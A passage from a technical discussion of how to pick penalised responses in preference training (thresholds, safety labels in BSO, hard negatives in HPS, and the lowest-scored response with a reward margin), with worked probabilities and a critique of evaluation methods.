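**An absolute threshold** can avoid penalising any response in a good pool. RePULSe used one to count bad outputs. But reward scores are reliable only for comparing responses to the same query, so a score of −6 may mean a dangerous answer to one query and a dull answer to another. With a threshold of −5, NEAT would penalise both film answers, including the one it also trains the model to imitate.

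**A separate safety label** addresses the confusion between harm and unhelpfulness directly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use data in which one label says which of two responses is more helpful and another says whether each response is unsafe. They define a combined reward

$$r_{\text{safe}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - C\,s(x, y)$$

where *r* measures helpfulness, *s* is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and *C* is the cost of being unsafe. If an unsafe answer has a helpfulness of 5 and a safe one has 2, the safe answer wins whenever *C* is above 3.

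A very large *C* would guarantee that safe responses rank above unsafe ones, but it makes training numerically unstable. Nguyen and colleagues get most of the same effect by changing the data. If only the more helpful response is unsafe, they swap the pair so that the safe response is preferred. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair, because a safe model should give neither response and their order hardly matters. They then train with a moderate *C*, which gives more weight to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They report that this improves the balance between safety and helpfulness. Their method uses a DPO-like comparison with a reference model, so their results do not show how well the labels would work with NEAT's penalty.

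A developer could use similar labels with NEAT by applying the penalty only to unsafe responses and the SFT term only to safe ones. The ranking loss could still discourage unhelpful answers. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, the model would then learn to give the curt refusal rather than the instructions, even though the instructions had the higher reward.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the labels. HH-RLHF records which of two responses workers chose, not whether each one is safe. A developer could use an automatic classifier, but the model would then learn from the classifier's errors. If the classifier mistook a good answer about killing a computer process for violent advice, the penalty would make over-refusal worse.

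**Hard negatives** are rejected responses that are difficult to tell apart from the preferred one. The argument for using them is that a model which can reject a near miss should easily reject something much worse. Zou and colleagues define "near" by reward score, and choose a rejected response *y* with probability

$$q(y \mid x) \propto e^{\gamma\, r(x, y)}$$

from all the responses except the best one. A positive γ favours high scores, and a negative γ favours low ones. With γ at 5, this rule would choose the toxic cleaning advice 92% of the time in the sink example and "Call a plumber" nearly all the rest of the time.

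The rule selects the dangerous advice only because the reward model overrated it. If the pool also contained a second good answer with a score of −2.2, the rule would choose it more than 99% of the time. Hard negatives are therefore a poor fit for NEAT, whose penalty does not weaken and could keep lowering the probability of a good answer. Razin and colleagues also found the most displacement when training against responses that closely resemble the preferred one, although they measured similarity by the model's hidden vectors, not by reward.

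Zou and colleagues tested their method, HPS, on Llama 3 8B. They generated 100 extra responses to each query with a model already trained on preferences, and scored them with a separate reward model. They trained ordinary DPO on the best and worst response to each query, and used the formula above to choose the rejected response for HPS. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, plus human ratings on 30 questions from HH-RLHF and a safety dataset.

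| Measure | DPO with the worst response | DPO with HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Gain of the preferred response over the rejected one, in log-likelihood | 0.35 | 2.72 |
| Human rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.93 |

HPS had a clearer advantage when a language model judged the answers, winning 58.7% of HH-RLHF comparisons and losing 13.6%. This is some evidence that the lowest-scored response is not the best one to penalise when there are many samples.

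Zou and colleagues' results are weak evidence about safety, however. They treat a larger gap in log-likelihood between the preferred and penalised responses as a sign of fewer harmful responses, but the gap can grow while both become less likely. They also sampled five answers per method and reported the highest-scoring one for each metric. If a model gave a harmful answer 10% of the time, all five would be harmful only once in 100,000 queries, so this procedure could hide almost all of its failures.

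The experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of which response is penalised either. During training, γ rose from −5 to 5, so HPS first mainly penalised the lowest-scored responses and later moved to hard negatives. One form of the HPS loss also multiplies the rejected response's term by the number of rejected candidates. With 100 candidates, this is like requiring the preferred response to lead by an extra log 100, or about 4.6, in the reward that the loss computes. Some of the larger gap may come from this multiplier.

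### The case for the minimum

Unlike using a threshold, picking the lowest-scored response only requires comparing responses to the same query, which the reward model was trained to do. It also requires no safety labels, and developers do not have to decide how bad a response must be to be penalised.

The size of the pool also affects how well the rule works. If 1% of a model's answers to a query are harmful, a pool of four samples contains a harmful answer about 4% of the time, and a pool of 100 contains one about 63% of the time. The lowest-scored response in a larger pool is therefore more likely to be harmful. But if 2% of samples are nonsense, a pool of 100 also has an 87% chance of containing some, and the nonsense may get the lowest score instead.

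A negative prompt takes less compute to get a bad response. Suppose the model follows it 80% of the time, and the reward model gives the response that results the lowest score in 90% of those cases. The penalty would then fall on a deliberately bad response for 72% of queries, even with three or four candidates in the pool. Answers that are obviously bad should also be easier to score correctly, since NEAT's reward model made far fewer errors on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs than on the difficult ones.

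In this example, the penalty would still fall on some other response for 28% of queries. A developer could avoid many of those cases without labels by applying the penalty only when the worst response is far enough behind the best:

$$r(x, y_{\text{best}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worst}}) > m$$

With *m* at 3, a person would prefer the best response to the penalised one at least 95% of the time, if the scores follow the usual formula. The two film answers differ by only 1.63, so NEAT would not penalise the second one. The advice to hold a screwdriver by its metal tip scored 6.5 points below the best response in the earlier example, so NEAT would still penalise it. The condition would also remove the penalty for queries where the model no longer produces bad answers, provided the program discards old samples. It would not help when the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, or when the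 response that scores far below the others is nonsense.
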